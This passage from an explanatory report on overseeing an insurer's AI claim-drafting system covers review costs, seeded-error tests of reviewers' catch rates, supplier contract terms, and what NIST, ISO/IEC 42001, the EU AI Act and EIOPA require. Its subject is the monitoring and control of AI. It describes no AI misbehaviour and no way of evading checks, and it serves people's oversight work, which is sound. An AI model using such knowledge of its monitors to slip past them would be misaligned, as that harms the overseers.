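By the end of the year the AI makes only 50 errors a month, and reviewers catch 20 of them at a cost of $50,000. The finance department will ask why the insurer spends $2,500 to catch one error.

It has a point, because even with no review, 50 errors a month would escape, which is half the limit. Each review now costs $5 and prevents $2.80 of loss, including the families' share. Whether the insurer should keep reviewing low-risk drafts depends on how far it has decided to let costs exceed benefits.

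The argument doesn't apply to seeded errors and re-checks, because the insurer needs them to measure the error rate. They took 7% of the money in the January plan. A fault like the one with storm dates costs the insurer $16,800 a month, so finding one four months earlier would pay for a year of measurement. But in a year without a fault, the same spending looks like waste, and a manager who cuts it will probably see no bad result for some time.

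The insurer can protect this money by tying it to the number of claims, at about 50 cents each, instead of the number of errors found. It can also require a safety review before cutting checks, as it would for a new model. Whoever proposes the cut would have to name a measure that would show the cut was a mistake, and the insurer would restore the money if that measure crossed its threshold. Better still, the desk could stop reviewing a random half of its low-risk claims for three months and re-check samples from both halves. Because errors are so rare, the trial could detect only a large difference.

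Some spending should end. Once the list of add-ons works, seeding many errors about add-ons teaches the insurer little.

### When the insurer buys its AI

Most insurers don't control every part of their AI. The *Impact Assessment Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reports that European insurers mostly develop AI systems themselves, but a high proportion have bought ready-made components or worked with suppliers. According to the association of European actuaries (AAE, 2025), insurers remain responsible for the AI they buy.

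After an incident, the supplier may hold the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that the more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted contracts to cover audit rights, incident notification and evidence preservation. They also noted that buying through government or company procurement channels can limit a customer's access to information during an incident. A claims desk might ask for the following terms, though the periods are only suggestions.

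| Subject | What the insurer asks for | What it can do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes | 30 days' notice, and use of the old version for another 90 days | Run the fixed tests every week |
| Logs | Model version, inputs, outputs and tool use for every draft, kept for a year | Record everything it sends and receives |
| Testing | Permission to run test claims and plant seeded errors | Look for another supplier |
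| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of a fault that may have affected its drafts | Re-check more decisions and follow the supplier's public notices |
| Switching off | Full access to claim files without the AI | Keep its own copy of the files |

The first of these terms would have let the desk keep using the old version for storm claims in July instead of settling 1,500 of them by hand.

A small customer may have little power to negotiate, but some suppliers let anyone choose a dated version of a model and stay on it until the supplier retires it. Suppliers also have limited reason to build monitoring features. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said customers have no incentive to pay extra for such features unless they see the need.

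### What the standards and the law ask for

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organisations to define who oversees an AI system, assess whether operators are proficient, monitor the system in use, plan for failures of suppliers' AI and have a way to switch the system off. The desk's programme includes all of these steps. But the framework sets no safety thresholds because ways of assessing and reducing risk vary so much, as NIST's Elham Tabassi explained at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025). Another speaker, Diana Burley, thought every organisation should already have limits on acceptable risk and apply them to AI as well.

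ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, requires a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, competent staff, monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate is evidence that the insurer has such a system, but the insurer could hold one even if its reviewers caught only 40% of errors.

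The EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. For many systems, these duties and the Act's incident-reporting rules won't apply until December 2027. The law that postponed them also softened the requirement to train staff in AI, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

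A desk that handles home insurance claims probably falls outside these duties. The insurance uses that count as high-risk are life and health underwriting, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*. Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that other AI in insurance must still meet the sector's own governance rules. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) sets out how those rules, including the ones on record-keeping and human oversight, apply to lower-risk AI. EIOPA also expects fallback plans, according to iason, a consultancy.

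None of these documents specifies a minimum catch rate, how often to test people without the AI, or how much loss of skill should trigger action. An insurer that appointed well-trained reviewers could still comply two years later, even if those reviewers had stopped reading the drafts closely. The US standards body knew that the human side needed more work, and it funded the workshops behind the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The workshop organisers looked for approaches that more detailed guidance could include.

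### What organisations do in practice

There is more evidence about how widely insurers use AI than about whether their safeguards work. In EIOPA's impact assessment, insurers said they mostly used simpler, explainable AI and usually had people overseeing it. An EIOPA survey reported in February 2026 found that about two-thirds of European insurers were using or piloting generative AI, mostly in early trials, and that governance was lagging. These are insurers' own accounts, and an insurer can truthfully report human oversight without knowing how many errors its overseers catch.

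Experts were already pessimistic in 2024, when 62% of the panel for MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. The panel was a small group of invited experts, so the figure doesn't measure what companies were doing. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance fails so often.

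None of this compares the harm done by organisations with and without a programme like the desk's. It's reasonable to expect measuring errors to help, but no one yet knows how many wrong refusals a detection lead prevents at an insurer.

### Where a small organisation should start

Experts on the MIT Sloan Management Review panel pointed out that smaller companies often can't afford dedicated risk staff. A firm with three reviewers doesn't need three lines or a certificate. Measurement is of little use if nobody can act on the result, so the firm should start by naming someone who can switch the AI off and by spending a day working without it.

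Next, it should plant 20 errors, which would cost about $400 at the invented desk's prices. If reviewers find 16, the true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. If they find eight, it's probably between 19% and 64%. These ranges are wide, but a result of eight would be a good reason not to give the reviewers more work.

The firm could then re-check 30 decisions a month for about $300, mainly to learn what kinds of error get through. Even if all 30 were correct, the escape rate could still be nearly 10%. The checker should be someone outside the daily work, such as a retired adjuster or a colleague from another firm who wants the same help in return. The firm should also record the date and the model's version with every decision, because this takes almost no effort and the information can't be reconstructed later.
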